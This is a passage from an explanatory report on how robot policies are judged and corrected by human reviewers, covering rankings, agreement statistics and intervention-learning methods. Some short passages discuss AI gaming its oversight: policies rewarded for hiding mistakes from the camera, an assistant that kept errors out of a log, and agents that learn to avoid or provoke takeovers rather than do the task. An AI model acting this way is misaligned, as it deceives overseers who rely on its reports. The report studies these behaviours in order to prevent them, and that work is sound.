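Agreement falls steadily as clips get longer. Length may not fully explain the drop, because two-armed robots appear more often in the long clips and only 35 clips run past 80 seconds. The kind of failure matters at least as much as length. Agreement was 0.81 on whether the robot followed the instruction and 0.79 on its progress with the task, but 0.63 on whether its movement was physically plausible. A reviewer can usually see which object the robot went for, but contact between a gripper and a cup is harder to judge from a flat image.

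These reviewers also worked far more carefully than most programmes have time for. They watched each clip more than once and slowed it down to mark when each failure began and ended, which took about 24 times the length of the clip. At that rate, the 300 mug videos from the test kitchen would take 80 hours to review, compared with a little over three hours for watching each once. Showing reviewers still images would save time, but in the long clips, 16 evenly spaced frames missed 68% of the failures that reviewers had marked.

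Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the reviewers were right. Two people who watched the 2017 gripper from the same angle could easily have agreed, wrongly, that it was holding the object.

### Adding cameras, people and sensor data

A second camera is the obvious way to catch a trick that works from one angle, since a gripper that appears closed around a mug from the front may be well short of it from the side. But the second camera has to show what the first one misses, and two cameras above the counter may both lose sight of a mug at the back of a cupboard. During training, the policy can also drift towards positions that neither camera sees well. Ordinary cameras can't measure how hard the gripper squeezes, however many there are. Every *RoboGaze* clip has a single view, so its results can't show how much a second view would improve human agreement.

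A person beside the robot can walk round the rack and check whether the mug wobbles. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that released an object too far above a surface because its depth estimate was wrong. The paper reports that a person can diagnose this error immediately, although it is difficult to detect from camera images alone.

The experiment tested a system in which an AI model writes a robot arm's program and revises it after corrections in plain language. In ten attempts at each of eight tasks, the arm succeeded 65 times out of 80 after corrections from an expert, and 30 times out of 80 after corrections from an AI model that reads images. On two simple tasks, moving a banana to a plate and a block to a basket, it did equally well with either source of corrections.

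This evidence for on-site review is weaker than it first appears. The depth error is one example, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often people caught such errors. They also compared people with an AI model, so their results can't separate the benefit of watching the arm directly from that of knowing more about objects. Some of the human advice, such as closing the gripper slowly so that a baseball doesn't slip, depended on that knowledge. A fair test would have the same person judge some attempts beside the robot and others on video.

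An on-site reviewer can closely watch only one robot at a time and can't replay a half-second slip unless somebody recorded it. In RoboColosseum, full-time operators ran and assessed thousands of attempts, so an organisation can review on site at that scale. Doing the same for a fleet working in private homes would be much harder.

Sensor traces can show what isn't visible in person or on camera. A graph of gripper force would show that the arm nearly crushed a mug, and the position estimate at each moment would show whether the robot was acting on old information. Chen and colleagues save a trace of the program as it runs, which helps the AI model find the step that failed, for example when the robot hasn't opened a drawer far enough.

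But a trace repeats the errors of the sensors behind it. In the case of the bad depth estimate, the robot's own data might show the object at the right height when it let go. The person beside the arm would see that error, but would need the force graph to notice the dangerous grip they missed. A trace is also useful only if the policy can't edit it. The assistant in the CUDA example controlled whether errors reached the log, so better evidence would require the operating system to record failures separately.

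### Letting reviewers answer "cannot tell"

Sometimes no more evidence is available, and a reviewer who has to choose between "success" and "failure" can only guess. *RoboGaze* gave its reviewers labels for an unclear final state, a blocked view and poor visibility. The reviewers used these labels for 113 of the 1,847 problems they recorded, or about 6%. The instructions also limited guessing. For example, a reviewer could report that an object had vanished only if there was visible evidence that nothing was covering it.

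A programme then has to decide how to count these answers. Suppose the arm makes 1,000 attempts and its gripper blocks the view of the mug in 100 of them. In the other 900, reviewers see 810 successes and 90 failures. If reviewers have to guess and they count every hidden attempt as a success, they report a success rate of 91%. Leaving out the hidden attempts gives 90%, which is right only if the arm succeeds equally often when the mug is hidden. If half of the hidden attempts succeeded, the true rate is 86%. Without more evidence, the programme can say only that the rate lies between 81%, if every hidden attempt failed, and 91%.

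The number of unclear attempts is itself useful. If it rises from 100 to 300 after an update, the new policy may be blocking the camera more often, and a success rate calculated from the remaining attempts would not show this.

Training makes the choice harder. If engineers discard every "cannot tell", the reward model must estimate the value of those attempts from similar clips, and the policy may still be rewarded for hiding its mistakes. Counting them all as failures removes that reward but brings back the problem of the overly suspicious reviewer. In the CUDA example, an assistant that sensibly stopped would get the same score as one that hid a failure, so training would favour continuing hopeless installations and logging them honestly. An arm might likewise avoid a good place at the back of the cupboard because its gripper blocks the view there. It is better to send unclear cases to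 someone who can check the mug or the full sensor record, and to keep the "cannot tell" label on any that remain unresolved.

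## Scores, comparisons and written critiques

After watching a whole attempt, or rollout, most reviewers of robots score it, pick the better of two, or write down what went right and wrong. Some programmes ask for all three. Any part of a reviewer's judgment that the format doesn't record is lost.

### What each form can express

A score places a single attempt on a scale, so it can show that two policies are both bad. In one part of RoboColosseum, Nguyen and colleagues trained five policies on the same 100 human demonstrations of each task, then scored 25 attempts by each policy. In the laptop-closing task, a policy earned a quarter of the marks for touching the lid and starting to lower it, and another quarter each for getting the lid halfway down, nearly closed and fully closed.

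| Policy | Average progress | Laptops fully closed, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92% | 17 |
| MolmoAct2 | 80% | 7 |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 51% | 5 |
| G0.5 | 26% | 0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 13% | 1 |

The two columns rank the last two policies in opposite orders. G0.5 started lowering the lid every time but stopped before halfway in 24 attempts, so it made twice as much progress as GR00T N1.7 but never closed the laptop. MolmoAct2 got the lid nearly shut 24 times but fully closed it only seven times. Somebody who wants the laptop closed needs the second column, while an engineer deciding what to repair learns more from the first.

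These reviewers had written criteria for every quarter of the scale. Without such criteria, two people may score the same performance 60 and 80. Scores also can't distinguish between performances that both earn the maximum. If two versions of the mug-racking arm both seat the mug, both get 100, even if one bangs it against the rack first.

A pairwise comparison can separate those two attempts without a common scale, because the reviewer only has to decide which was better. But it doesn't measure how good either one was. A reviewer who watches one arm drop the mug and the other smash it can still prefer the first, and the result looks the same as a slight preference between two excellent attempts.

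A written critique can explain the choice and name a fault that nobody thought to ask about, but critiques are much harder to add up. If 12 critiques out of 1,000 mention a hard knock against the rack, the true number of knocks could be far higher, because other reviewers may have missed one or thought it too minor to mention.

### From wins to a ranking

Most programmes turn comparisons into a ranking with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each policy a single number, its ability θ, and predicts that policy A beats policy B with probability

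P = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB).

Christiano and colleagues used the same formula for pairs of clips, with a total for each clip where this version has an ability for each policy. Only the difference between the abilities matters, and rearranging the formula gives that difference from the share of wins:

θA − θB = ln(P / (1 − P)).

A policy that wins 70 of 100 comparisons has a log-odds lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Leaderboards often multiply log-odds by about 174 to get a chess-like scale, on which the same lead is 147 points. This figure looks more exact than it is, because with 100 comparisons the 95% confidence interval for the log-odds lead runs from about 0.42 to 1.27. The policy's true share of wins could therefore be anywhere from 60% to 78%.

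Telling which of two policies is better takes far more comparisons when they are closely matched. About 20 comparisons can show that a policy that wins 70% of the time is better, but showing this for a policy that wins 52% of the time takes about 2,400.

The abilities also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has run. If A leads B by 0.85 and B leads C by 0.85, then A leads C by about 1.7 and should win 84% of their comparisons. This saves a lot of robot time, but it assumes that one number can describe a policy. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all by the same margin, the model gives the three policies equal abilities and predicts an even split for every pair.

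A programme needs a rule for ties. It can count each tie as half a win, add a term for ties to the model, or drop them. Dropping them can exaggerate a lead. Suppose 80 of 100 comparisons are ties and a policy wins 14 of the other 20. With the ties dropped, its win rate is 70% and it gets the same lead of 0.85, although reviewers usually couldn't tell the two policies apart.

### Reviewers who set their own tasks

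RoboArena applied this method to real robots at seven universities. Every site had the same equipment, a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper on a movable table. In the sessions Atreya and colleagues describe, the reviewer first asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and returns only their network addresses, so the reviewer can't tell which policies they are.

The reviewer then arranges a scene from whatever is at hand and writes an instruction. The first policy runs until it finishes the task or runs out of time. The reviewer puts everything back as it was and runs the second policy. Both runs in a pair must start from closely matched conditions, but the next pair can use a different task in a different room.

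Afterwards the reviewer gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which one they preferred and writes down why. The score measures the furthest point the policy reached, so an arm that lifted a mug over the rack and then dropped it could still get credit for the lift. Reviewers decide for themselves what makes one attempt preferable.

Benchmarks normally use a fixed set of tasks, because otherwise a policy might score well only by drawing the easy ones. RoboArena avoids much of this problem by testing both policies in a pair on the same scene. Because reviewers could choose the tasks, their 612 comparisons of seven policies covered dozens of scenes and hundreds of instructions, including unplugging, dusting and removing a cap.

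In 11% of the comparisons, or about 67, the scores and the preference disagreed. Sometimes the preferred policy had the lower score, and sometimes the scores were equal. For example, two policies moved a computer mouse to the right place, but one dropped it on the way and had to pick it up. Two others closed a drawer most of the way, and the reviewer preferred the one that went straight to it over the one that wandered towards some plastic food.

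In another pair, both policies picked up a cup instead of pushing it. The reviewer preferred one because it returned to its starting position afterwards, while the other kept grabbing at the cup. The preference alone would count as a win for a policy that had not followed its instruction. This case supports Atreya and colleagues' recommendation to report rankings from both scores and preferences.

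### Checking the ranking against a larger one

To check whether 612 comparisons ranked the policies correctly, Atreya and colleagues built a reference ranking. After each comparison, the reviewer also ran the other five policies on the same task and scored them. The reference ranking ordered the seven policies by their average progress scores across all 4,284 rollouts (7 × 612).

The researchers then compared RoboArena with a conventional test that some of them had used in earlier work on policies for this robot. The test had 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. RoboArena's comparison-based ranking matched the reference ranking more closely than the fixed test's did, and it was already good after about 100 comparisons. The fixed test's ranking stabilised about as quickly but was less accurate.

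Part of this advantage comes from the design of the check. The reference used the same tasks and reviewers as the comparisons, and 1,224 of its 4,284 rollouts came from the comparisons. The fixed test had to predict results on tasks it didn't contain. It would have been fairer to measure both against new tasks from new reviewers. It is still reasonable to expect hundreds of varied tasks to measure a general-purpose policy's performance better than 17 do, and RoboArena is evidence for that, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

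Ordinary Bradley–Terry treats every comparison as a repeat of the same contest, which doesn't suit reviewers who invent their tasks. Atreya and colleagues therefore wrote a version that sorts the comparisons into types of task:

P(A beats B) = the sum over all types t of w(t) × s(A, t) × (1 − s(B, t)).

Here w(t) is the share of comparisons that belong to type t, and s(A, t) is the chance that A solves a task of that type. This chance depends on A's overall ability, the difficulty of the type, and an adjustment for how well the type suits A. Nobody labels the comparisons by type, so the fitting procedure estimates which type each one probably belongs to, adjusts the abilities and difficulties to match, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

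On an easy task, the better policy might succeed 98% of the time and the worse one 95%. Only the better one succeeds in about 5% of those comparisons, so they provide little evidence about which is better. On a harder task, with success rates of 62% and 38%, only the better one succeeds in about 38% of comparisons. A model that accounts for task difficulty doesn't treat near-ties on easy tasks as evidence that the policies are equally good.

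This version came closest to the reference, ahead of ordinary Bradley–Terry and Elo, the chess method that updates ratings after each game. A plain average of the progress scores from the compared rollouts also did well. The more elaborate model must infer a lot from preferences alone. At its default setting of 60 types, it fits 420 policy adjustments to 612 comparisons, and it relies on a penalty against large values to avoid fitting noise.

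An AI model compiled the written reasons into a separate report on each policy, with links to the videos so that researchers could check its claims. The report on the strongest policy, π0-FAST-DROID, included details that a single rank can't convey. It described reliable picking, placing and cloth handling but poor tool use, and noted that the policy moved when told to do absolutely nothing.

Atreya and colleagues name four limits of RoboArena. They tested only one kind of robot. Because every scene differs, it is hard to change only the camera angle and keep everything else constant. They didn't test what happens if a reviewer votes at random or deliberately misleads. And a ranking may stop reflecting real performance once developers optimise for it, as has already happened with crowd-sourced rankings elsewhere in AI.

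### Paid strangers and simulated videos

Simulation lets researchers change one thing at a time. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from a video of a real robot and use software to build a simulated copy of the scene. The software calculates where the camera was, makes three-dimensional models of the objects and tunes the simulated arm until it moves like the real one. Policies then attempt the task in the copy, where the researchers can swap the background, shift its colours or move the objects without changing anything else.

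Reviewers can also judge simulated attempts without a robot. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, watched pairs of videos and made 8,749 comparisons of six policies across 70 scenes. They first had to judge at least eight of ten easy pairs correctly. For each later pair, they described what both robots did, then chose a winner or a tie.

Jangir and colleagues report, without giving figures, that workers chose more accurately when they also had to write a critique. This is plausible because workers have to watch both videos to describe them. If the effect is real, requiring written critiques improves the workers' choices even if nobody reads the critiques.

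Jangir and colleagues leave ties out when they calculate the ranking, so it may exaggerate the gaps between policies that workers often found equal. The larger doubt is whether a ranking from simulation holds for real robots. They checked this on a single task, putting a carrot on a plate, with three policies. Two succeeded in both settings and one failed in both. That is encouraging but very little evidence. They also acknowledge that simulators still reproduce fine contact poorly, such as plugging in a charger, and reviewers can't notice a failure that the simulator doesn't reproduce, such as a mug slipping in the gripper.

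### How repeatable a ranking is

RoboColosseum offers better evidence on reliability because it collected many more real comparisons, over the 41 days to 28 October 2026. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight models: five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7). The general-purpose models command one movement at a time and look at new camera images before each one.

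The procedure resembles RoboArena's, with concealed identities, matched starts and tasks of the reviewer's choosing. Reviewers also rate each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. The main ranking uses each model's successes and failures instead of the reviewers' preferences, and assumes that

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the model's ability and β is the difficulty of the task. If both models succeed, the task was probably easy, and if both fail, it was probably hard. Ordinary Bradley–Terry would treat the two results as the same tie. The reviewer's rating provides a first estimate of difficulty, which the results can then shift.

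After an initial round, the software chose most pairs by how much another comparison would reduce the uncertainty about them. If two pairs had equally variable results, it was about 30 times as likely to choose one with 10 previous comparisons as one with 100. This method cut the number of comparisons needed for 90% agreement with the programme's full ranking by at least half.

At 90% agreement, about three of the 28 pairs formed by eight models would still be in the wrong order. Reaching 95% with random samples took about 4,755 comparisons. Even this figure makes the method look slightly better than it is, because those comparisons are more than four-fifths of the 5,699 in the full ranking, and two rankings that share most of their data tend to agree.

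A second test avoids that overlap. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two halves, ranked the models separately in each half and counted how many pairs of models were in the same order in both. The order matched for about 85% of pairs on the Franka arm and on a two-armed robot called YAM. On the SO-101, a cheap single arm, it matched for 59%, where chance alone would give 50%. A buyer of that arm could therefore get a substantially different ranking from a different set of sites.

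Rankings also changed with how the policies were used. Without extra training for each task, π0.5 came last of the five vision-language-action models on the Franka arm, but it came first after training on 100 demonstrations per task. The two parts of the study used different tasks and starting versions, so training may not explain the whole reversal. Still, the first ranking would have been a poor guide for someone who planned to train a policy for their own kitchen.

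### A high rank and a rare accident

Even a repeatable ranking doesn't show how likely a policy is to fail. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between policies' abilities, so the ranking would stay the same if every policy got worse by the same amount. In RoboColosseum, MolmoAct2 led the five vision-language-action models in all six task categories. Nguyen and colleagues estimated its chance of beating an average model at 58% to 77%, depending on the category and counting a tie as half a win, but it completed only 6% to 13% of its tasks.

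Rare accidents are even harder to see in a ranking. Suppose the new version of the mug-racking arm would win 70% of its comparisons with the old one if it never broke anything, but it breaks something once in 200 attempts, or about every ten days if it racks 20 mugs a day. Even if it lost every comparison in which it broke something, its share of wins would fall only to 69.65% and its lead from 0.85 to 0.83. Detecting that drop would take about 66,000 comparisons.

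A ranking can become stable long before anyone sees a rare accident. In RoboArena, 100 comparisons of seven policies gave each policy about 29 attempts. A policy that breaks something once in 200 attempts has an 86% chance of completing 29 without an accident. The reference ranking used 612 attempts per policy, which reduces that chance to about 5%. But 612 attempts without an accident would still be compatible with an accident rate of almost 1 in 200.

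Choosing matches by uncertainty makes this worse for any policy whose rank is already clear, because the software is less likely to run that policy again, leaving fewer attempts in which an accident could happen. Reviewers who choose tasks are also unlikely to put a glass on the edge of a counter near a child's hand, and they should not do so with an untested policy.

Scores don't solve the problem unless accidents have their own category. In RoboColosseum's fixed-task part, reviewers could stop an attempt that threatened to damage the robot or its surroundings, and the attempt then scored zero and counted as a failure. LingBot-VLA v2 scored zero for putting a marker in a holder, after 25 unsuccessful attempts. It also scored zero for putting a cup in a drawer, where reviewers stopped testing after one attempt for safety reasons. Nguyen and colleagues mark the second zero with a note, but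 both zeros affect an average in the same way.

Defenders of comparisons can reasonably reply that rankings are for choosing between policies, while other tests are for establishing that a policy is safe. Atreya and colleagues keep the two apart by having a trained person run each new policy on a few tasks, ready to intervene, before it joins RoboArena. They also describe RoboArena as a complement to smaller, targeted tests. Gao and colleagues likewise treat safety, which they define as keeping risks within stated limits, as separate from how well a policy maintains its performance when conditions change.

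Collecting comparisons can also help to find hazards, because it produces videos, scores and written reasons for many unfamiliar scenes. The report on π0-FAST-DROID, the strongest policy in the group, lists overshooting and colliding with cabinets or shelves among the policy's common failures. The written critiques revealed this fault, which matters a great deal in a home and didn't show in the ranking.

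The reply works if somebody then counts the collisions. That requires asking a separate question about every rollout, such as whether the robot hit, dropped or endangered anything, and recording how many attempts the answers cover. RoboArena's preliminary safety test can't supply this count because it covers only a few scenes and tasks and is meant to protect the laboratories' robots.

Using the ranking to shortlist policies for safety testing could exclude cautious ones. Several RoboArena reviewers preferred the policy that moved faster or more decisively when both had made the same progress. Their comments are not evidence that the faster policies were more dangerous. But if an arm is slow because it keeps its distance from people, reviewers with the same preference could rank it too low to be tested for accidents.

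## Corrections made while the robot acts

Correcting a robot while it acts, by showing or telling it what to do instead, changes the rest of the attempt, whereas judging a finished attempt does not. Suppose an operator takes control as the arm is about to lower a mug into the gap between two slots on the rack. The mug ends up in a slot, and the correction gives the engineers a useful training example. But they can't know whether the policy would have recovered by itself, so the attempt is no longer a clean measurement of how the policy performs without help.

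### Why small errors grow

Most corrections build on *imitation learning*, in which people demonstrate a task and a network learns to make similar movements in similar situations. Skilled demonstrators rarely make the robot's mistakes, so they rarely show how to recover from them. If the arm drifts a centimetre off course, the camera image no longer matches the demonstrations. The next movement is then likely to be worse and the drift grows, a problem researchers call *compounding error*.

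Suppose the arm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going off course at each step and never recovers. In a 100-step task, it spends an average of about 5 steps off course. In a 200-step task, the average is about 19, nearly four times as many. If it always recovered by the next step, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is a training method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. It collects an expert's advice on the situations that the robot itself gets into:

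1. Train a policy on human demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask an expert what they would have done in each situation.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train the policy again.
5. Repeat from step 2.

If the arm drifts left, the expert tells it to move right, a correction the original demonstrations may never have shown. But the expert has to label every situation the robot reaches, including those a competent robot would never reach. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) add in *Learning from Interventions* that experts who give advice without controlling the robot tend to respond late and then overcorrect.

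The human-gated version, HG-DAgger, changes steps 2 and 3. The expert watches the robot, takes over when they think it necessary, brings it back on course and returns control. Only the expert's movements go into the training data. This is easier for the expert, but it discards the robot's mistakes and everything the robot did while the expert saw no need to step in.

### What a takeover teaches

Spencer and colleagues designed *Expert Intervention Learning* to use the discarded parts as well. The robot keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how well things will go if it takes action a in situation s. A threshold B marks the point at which an action is good enough. Each part of a supervised attempt then places a constraint on the estimates:

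- While the expert leaves the robot alone, Q(s, a) should be at least B.
- Just before the expert takes over, Q(s, a) should be below B.
- While the expert is in control, the expert's action should have at least as high a value as any alternative.

Suppose a robot arm carries a mug upright for six seconds and then tilts it for one, and the operator takes over to level it. Carrying the mug upright counts as good enough, tilting it counts as bad, and levelling it ranks above the other options at that moment. Training adjusts the value estimates to fit these constraints, and the policy then favours actions with high estimated value.

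The constraints don't rank two acceptable ways of carrying a mug, so the robot learns acceptable behaviour, not necessarily the best. But the method needs little human effort. In a driving task, it learned from scratch to avoid collisions using about one minute of expert control.

Deciding which actions count as "just before" a takeover is harder. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The robot's individual movements were about as good when people took over as when they didn't, but people usually took over after its progress had stalled or reversed. A method that marks the last few movements before a takeover as bad may therefore mislabel some that were fine.

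The researchers built a simulated supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. Six training methods ranked in the same order in tests with this supervisor as in tests with real people. If people supervising the mug arm also step in when progress stalls, they may, like the progress-based failure detectors, be slow to stop a dangerous movement that is getting the mug to the rack. The study didn't test hazards of this kind.

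### What silence means

Treating silence as approval assumes that the supervisor was watching, noticed the problem and had time to react. These conditions are hard to meet because the work can be exhausting, as *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) points out.

People also have different reasons for waiting. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a mobile robot relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping. One experienced operator deliberately gave the robot time to explore and stepped in when it navigated inefficiently. A novice who doesn't step in may not have noticed a problem, while an experienced operator may have noticed it and decided to wait. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) adds that a supervisor might be much stricter where safety is at stake than elsewhere.

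When an operator's attention is divided, the lack of a correction is even weaker evidence that an attempt was sound. Suppose that 50 of an arm's 1,000 attempts are faulty, and that an operator notices and corrects 90% of the faults that occur while they are watching. An operator with one arm to watch corrects 45 attempts and leaves 955 alone, of which five, or about 0.5%, are faulty. An operator who divides their time equally between five arms sees only 10 of each arm's 50 faulty attempts and corrects nine. They leave 991 of each arm's attempts alone, of which 41, or 4.1%, are faulty. That is close to the 5% fault rate for all attempts, so engineers learn very little from this operator's silence.

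Late takeovers also teach robots the wrong behaviour. A person who takes control just before a robot hits a tree shows it how to avoid the tree, but not how to stay on the path. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured the effect of delay on a simulated walking robot, using an automated expert in place of a person. Policies trained with HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data scored 4,165 points with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long delays.

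The same researchers had people supervise a simulated car on a four-lane road. Some reacted too late, and others waited to see whether the car would recover. The table shows how often each training method produced a car that crashed or left its side of the road.

| Training method | Four-lane road | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
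| Learning from Delayed Interventions | 34% | 24% | 40% |

Treating silence as approval made the car drive fast and crash every time on the four-lane road. On the roundabout, the same assumption worked slightly better than ignoring silence, so it isn't always harmful.

In Learning from Delayed Interventions, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, supervisors rate how late each takeover was on a four-level scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that has already happened or that they can't prevent. The method then compares stretches of driving, using the formula that Christiano and colleagues applied to pairs of clips. It can rank a stretch where a distracted supervisor took over as worse than one where an alert supervisor didn't, because the driving was probably very bad in the first and good in the second. It doesn't rank the two stretches if the alert supervisor took over and the distracted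 one didn't, because the alert one may have reacted to a small wobble.

Part of the improvement on the four-lane road came from extra drives without a supervisor, in which any crash counted as the most delayed kind of takeover. Without those drives, the failure rate was 50% instead of 34%. It was 58% when the researchers used each drive's planned delay instead of the delay that supervisors reported. Both results were still better than those of the older methods.

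A more cautious approach is to learn nothing from actions that nobody watched. *Parenting* (2019) tested this in a small grid world with a forbidden shortcut. People trained the agent while a supervisor was present, and the researchers then removed the supervisor. The agent still took the best route in 96 of 100 trials and hit a wall in the other four. An organisation could do something similar with robots by recording which video feed the operator had open and ignoring the operator's silence about the others.

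A robot can learn to avoid takeovers without learning to do the task, even when its supervisor is attentive. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* describes a simulated landing task in which two algorithms learned to avoid takeovers, one by landing and the other by staying away from the ground.

### Using corrections without copying them

People who take over from a robot often do so clumsily. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that corrections were worse than planned demonstrations, and that the fully trained robot often chose a different action from its supervisor's. Several methods from 2026 therefore use corrections as clues about where to look for a better action.

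In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), Singh, Caniot and colleagues tested one such method on a humanoid made by the French company Enchanted Tools. The robot's policies usually got close to the goal but failed at the last precise movement. For each of three tasks, a person watched about eight to ten attempts and nudged the arm with a handheld controller when necessary.

The researchers then trained a *gate*, a small network that determines when the robot needs help from a second, corrective network. They trained it on the five recorded moments before each nudge, because the nudge changes what the robot sees. In ten attempts without a person, a gate trained on moments during the nudges never switched on, whereas the gate trained on the moments before switched on in all ten. But in new recordings of the robot inserting a marker into a groove, that gate detected only 17 of the 36 points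 at which a person began to correct the arm.

The nudges also showed which directions of movement to search. The arm has seven joints, but people mostly moved them in two or three combinations, which accounted for at least 96% of the squared size of the corrections. The robot tried small movements in those directions while the gate was on, and reinforcement learning favoured movements that led to success. The table compares this with a network that only copied the nudges.

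| Successes out of 12 | Original policy | Copying the nudges | Searching near the nudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Inserting a marker | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Average success rose from 33.3% to 75.0% with the search, while copying did slightly worse overall than the unchanged policy. Twelve attempts are few, and the copying network could move all seven joints freely, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying. It shows, however, that a robot can perform worse even after a person gives it good corrections.

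Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, most of them at the Chinese robot company AgiBot, found that people correct some parts of a movement more consistently than others. When they corrected an arm that was plugging in a phone charger, the spread of their corrections was about three times as large for the most variable joint as for the most consistent one. BEE therefore predicts both the human correction, h, and its spread, σ, for each dimension of the movement. It limits how far the robot's action, a, may depart from the prediction, measured as

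deviation = the average of (a − h)² / σ² over all dimensions.

A departure of two degrees counts as 4 where the spread is one degree, but only 0.44 where the spread is three. The robot therefore stays close to the person where people are consistent and has more freedom to find its own solution where they vary.

On three real tasks and one simulated one, BEE succeeded in an average of 91.2% of trials, compared with 38.8% for the original policy, 57.5% for a rival method that also learns from corrections, and 42.1% for one that takes no human corrections. All the methods had the same small amount of robot data. On the charger task, the correction-based rival reached 58% with that amount but about 97% with roughly three times as much, so BEE's main advantage there was that it needed less data.

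Teegavarapu and colleagues give the robot a bonus for each corrected action and use the task reward to train the rest of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, part of that bonus would spread back to the actions that led the human to take over, and the robot could learn to provoke more takeovers. They prevent this by calculating the value of later steps from a second estimate that excludes the bonus. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus has less influence. Success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of competing methods.

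### Corrections in words

A one-sentence correction can be enough when the robot has the right plan and only misjudges a movement. In experiments by Kwon and colleagues, a person watched a failed attempt and wrote something like "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model turned this into a small push in that direction during that interval, and the existing policy did everything else.

After the researchers moved the base of a real arm, it picked up and placed familiar objects in 10 of 30 attempts. One corrective sentence for each failing run of ten attempts raised this to 30 of 30, and the same happened in a second set-up. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. But folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed in all 30 attempts with or without a sentence, because a correction can't give the robot a plan it lacks. A correction that helps one attempt can also spoil another.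 When the researchers applied one correction to all 50 attempts at a simulated microwave task, it fixed five of the nine failures but caused eight of the 41 successes to fail.

Those sentences worked like a fixed adjustment, and the robot learned nothing general from them. In *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), the person takes over and gives a reason, such as keeping the mug upright while placing it. An AI model uses the recording and the reason to write a rule as a small program, which specifies when the rule applies and how badly a movement would break it. The software checks that the program scores the robot's behaviour before the takeover as worse than the person's correction. When the rule applies later, the robot compares several possible movements and chooses the one that breaks it least.

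With three to six corrections for each real task, the robot completed an average of 61.0% of the stages, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In a simulated task with a coffee mug, it reached 84% success after eight corrections, while retraining in the style of HG-DAgger reached 28% with more corrections. However, the rules concern positions and shapes, so they can't directly express a correction such as "grip it less hard".

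Saved corrections can also reduce people's later work. Chen and colleagues had six participants correct a robot that was placing a cup on a table, then move on to a similar task with a box and a shelf. With the saved corrections, the second task took an average of 0.83 requests for help per trial, compared with 4.67 without them, and three participants didn't have to correct the robot at all. Each participant reused their own corrections, so the experiment didn't test whether one person's advice suits another.

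### What a robot company reports

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the American company Physical Intelligence trains robots on demonstrations, independent attempts and corrections. The tasks were folding laundry, making espresso on a commercial machine and assembling cardboard boxes. The baseline was the same model trained on demonstrations, before it learned from its own attempts.

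One network estimates how many steps remain until the robot succeeds. If an action lowers this estimate by more than a set amount, the software labels it "positive", and otherwise "negative". The policy trains on actions with both labels, and at run time it receives the "positive" label as an instruction. Every human correction gets a positive label, which the researchers call reasonable if experts always make good corrections.

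The robot more than doubled its successes per hour and roughly halved its failure rate on the hardest tasks, which were folding varied laundry and making espresso. In the laundry test, it had to fold a button-up shirt and stack it within 500 seconds. The company also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours and fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

These are the company's own measurements, and the gains come from the robot's independent practice as well as from corrections. Amin and colleagues consider corrections useful mainly for large mistakes and for showing the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone. They don't expect corrections to fix everything, because taking over disrupts the task and even experts' corrections vary in quality. Occasional corrections also do little for subtler problems, such as a robot that is slightly too slow throughout.

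### When two supervisors disagree

Suppose the mug arm keeps lowering mugs into the gap between two slots on the rack. The centre of each slot is six centimetres from the middle of the gap. One supervisor always moves the mug to the left slot and the other to the right, and either correction seats the mug. If they correct the arm equally often, the average correction is zero, so a policy that learns this average still drops the mug into the gap.

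A common way to train a policy is to minimise the squared distance between its movements and the human ones. A policy that puts the mug in the middle of the gap is six centimetres from every correction, so its average squared error is 36. A policy that puts it in the left slot matches half the corrections exactly and is 12 centimetres from the others, so its average is 72. Training therefore favours putting the mug in the gap, where neither supervisor ever put one.

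A majority doesn't necessarily solve this. If 70% of the corrections go left, the average is 2.4 centimetres left of the middle. If a mug must be within two centimetres of a slot's centre to stay on the rack, at least five in six corrections must go the same way for the average to be close enough.

Expert Intervention Learning has a related problem. When the arm heads for the right slot, one supervisor takes over and the other doesn't, so the same movement counts as bad in one recording and good enough in another.

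The newer methods would probably handle this case better, though none of the experiments tested it. Singh and colleagues find their search directions by squaring the corrections, so corrections to the left and right don't cancel out. The robot would try movements to both sides, and the reward for seating a mug would favour whichever worked. BEE would predict a correction in the middle of the gap, but with a large spread, so the reward could guide the arm towards either slot. Zhao and colleagues leave training with several operators to future work. Amin and colleagues' policy can represent several distinct movements for the same situation, so it might learn both placements without mixing them.

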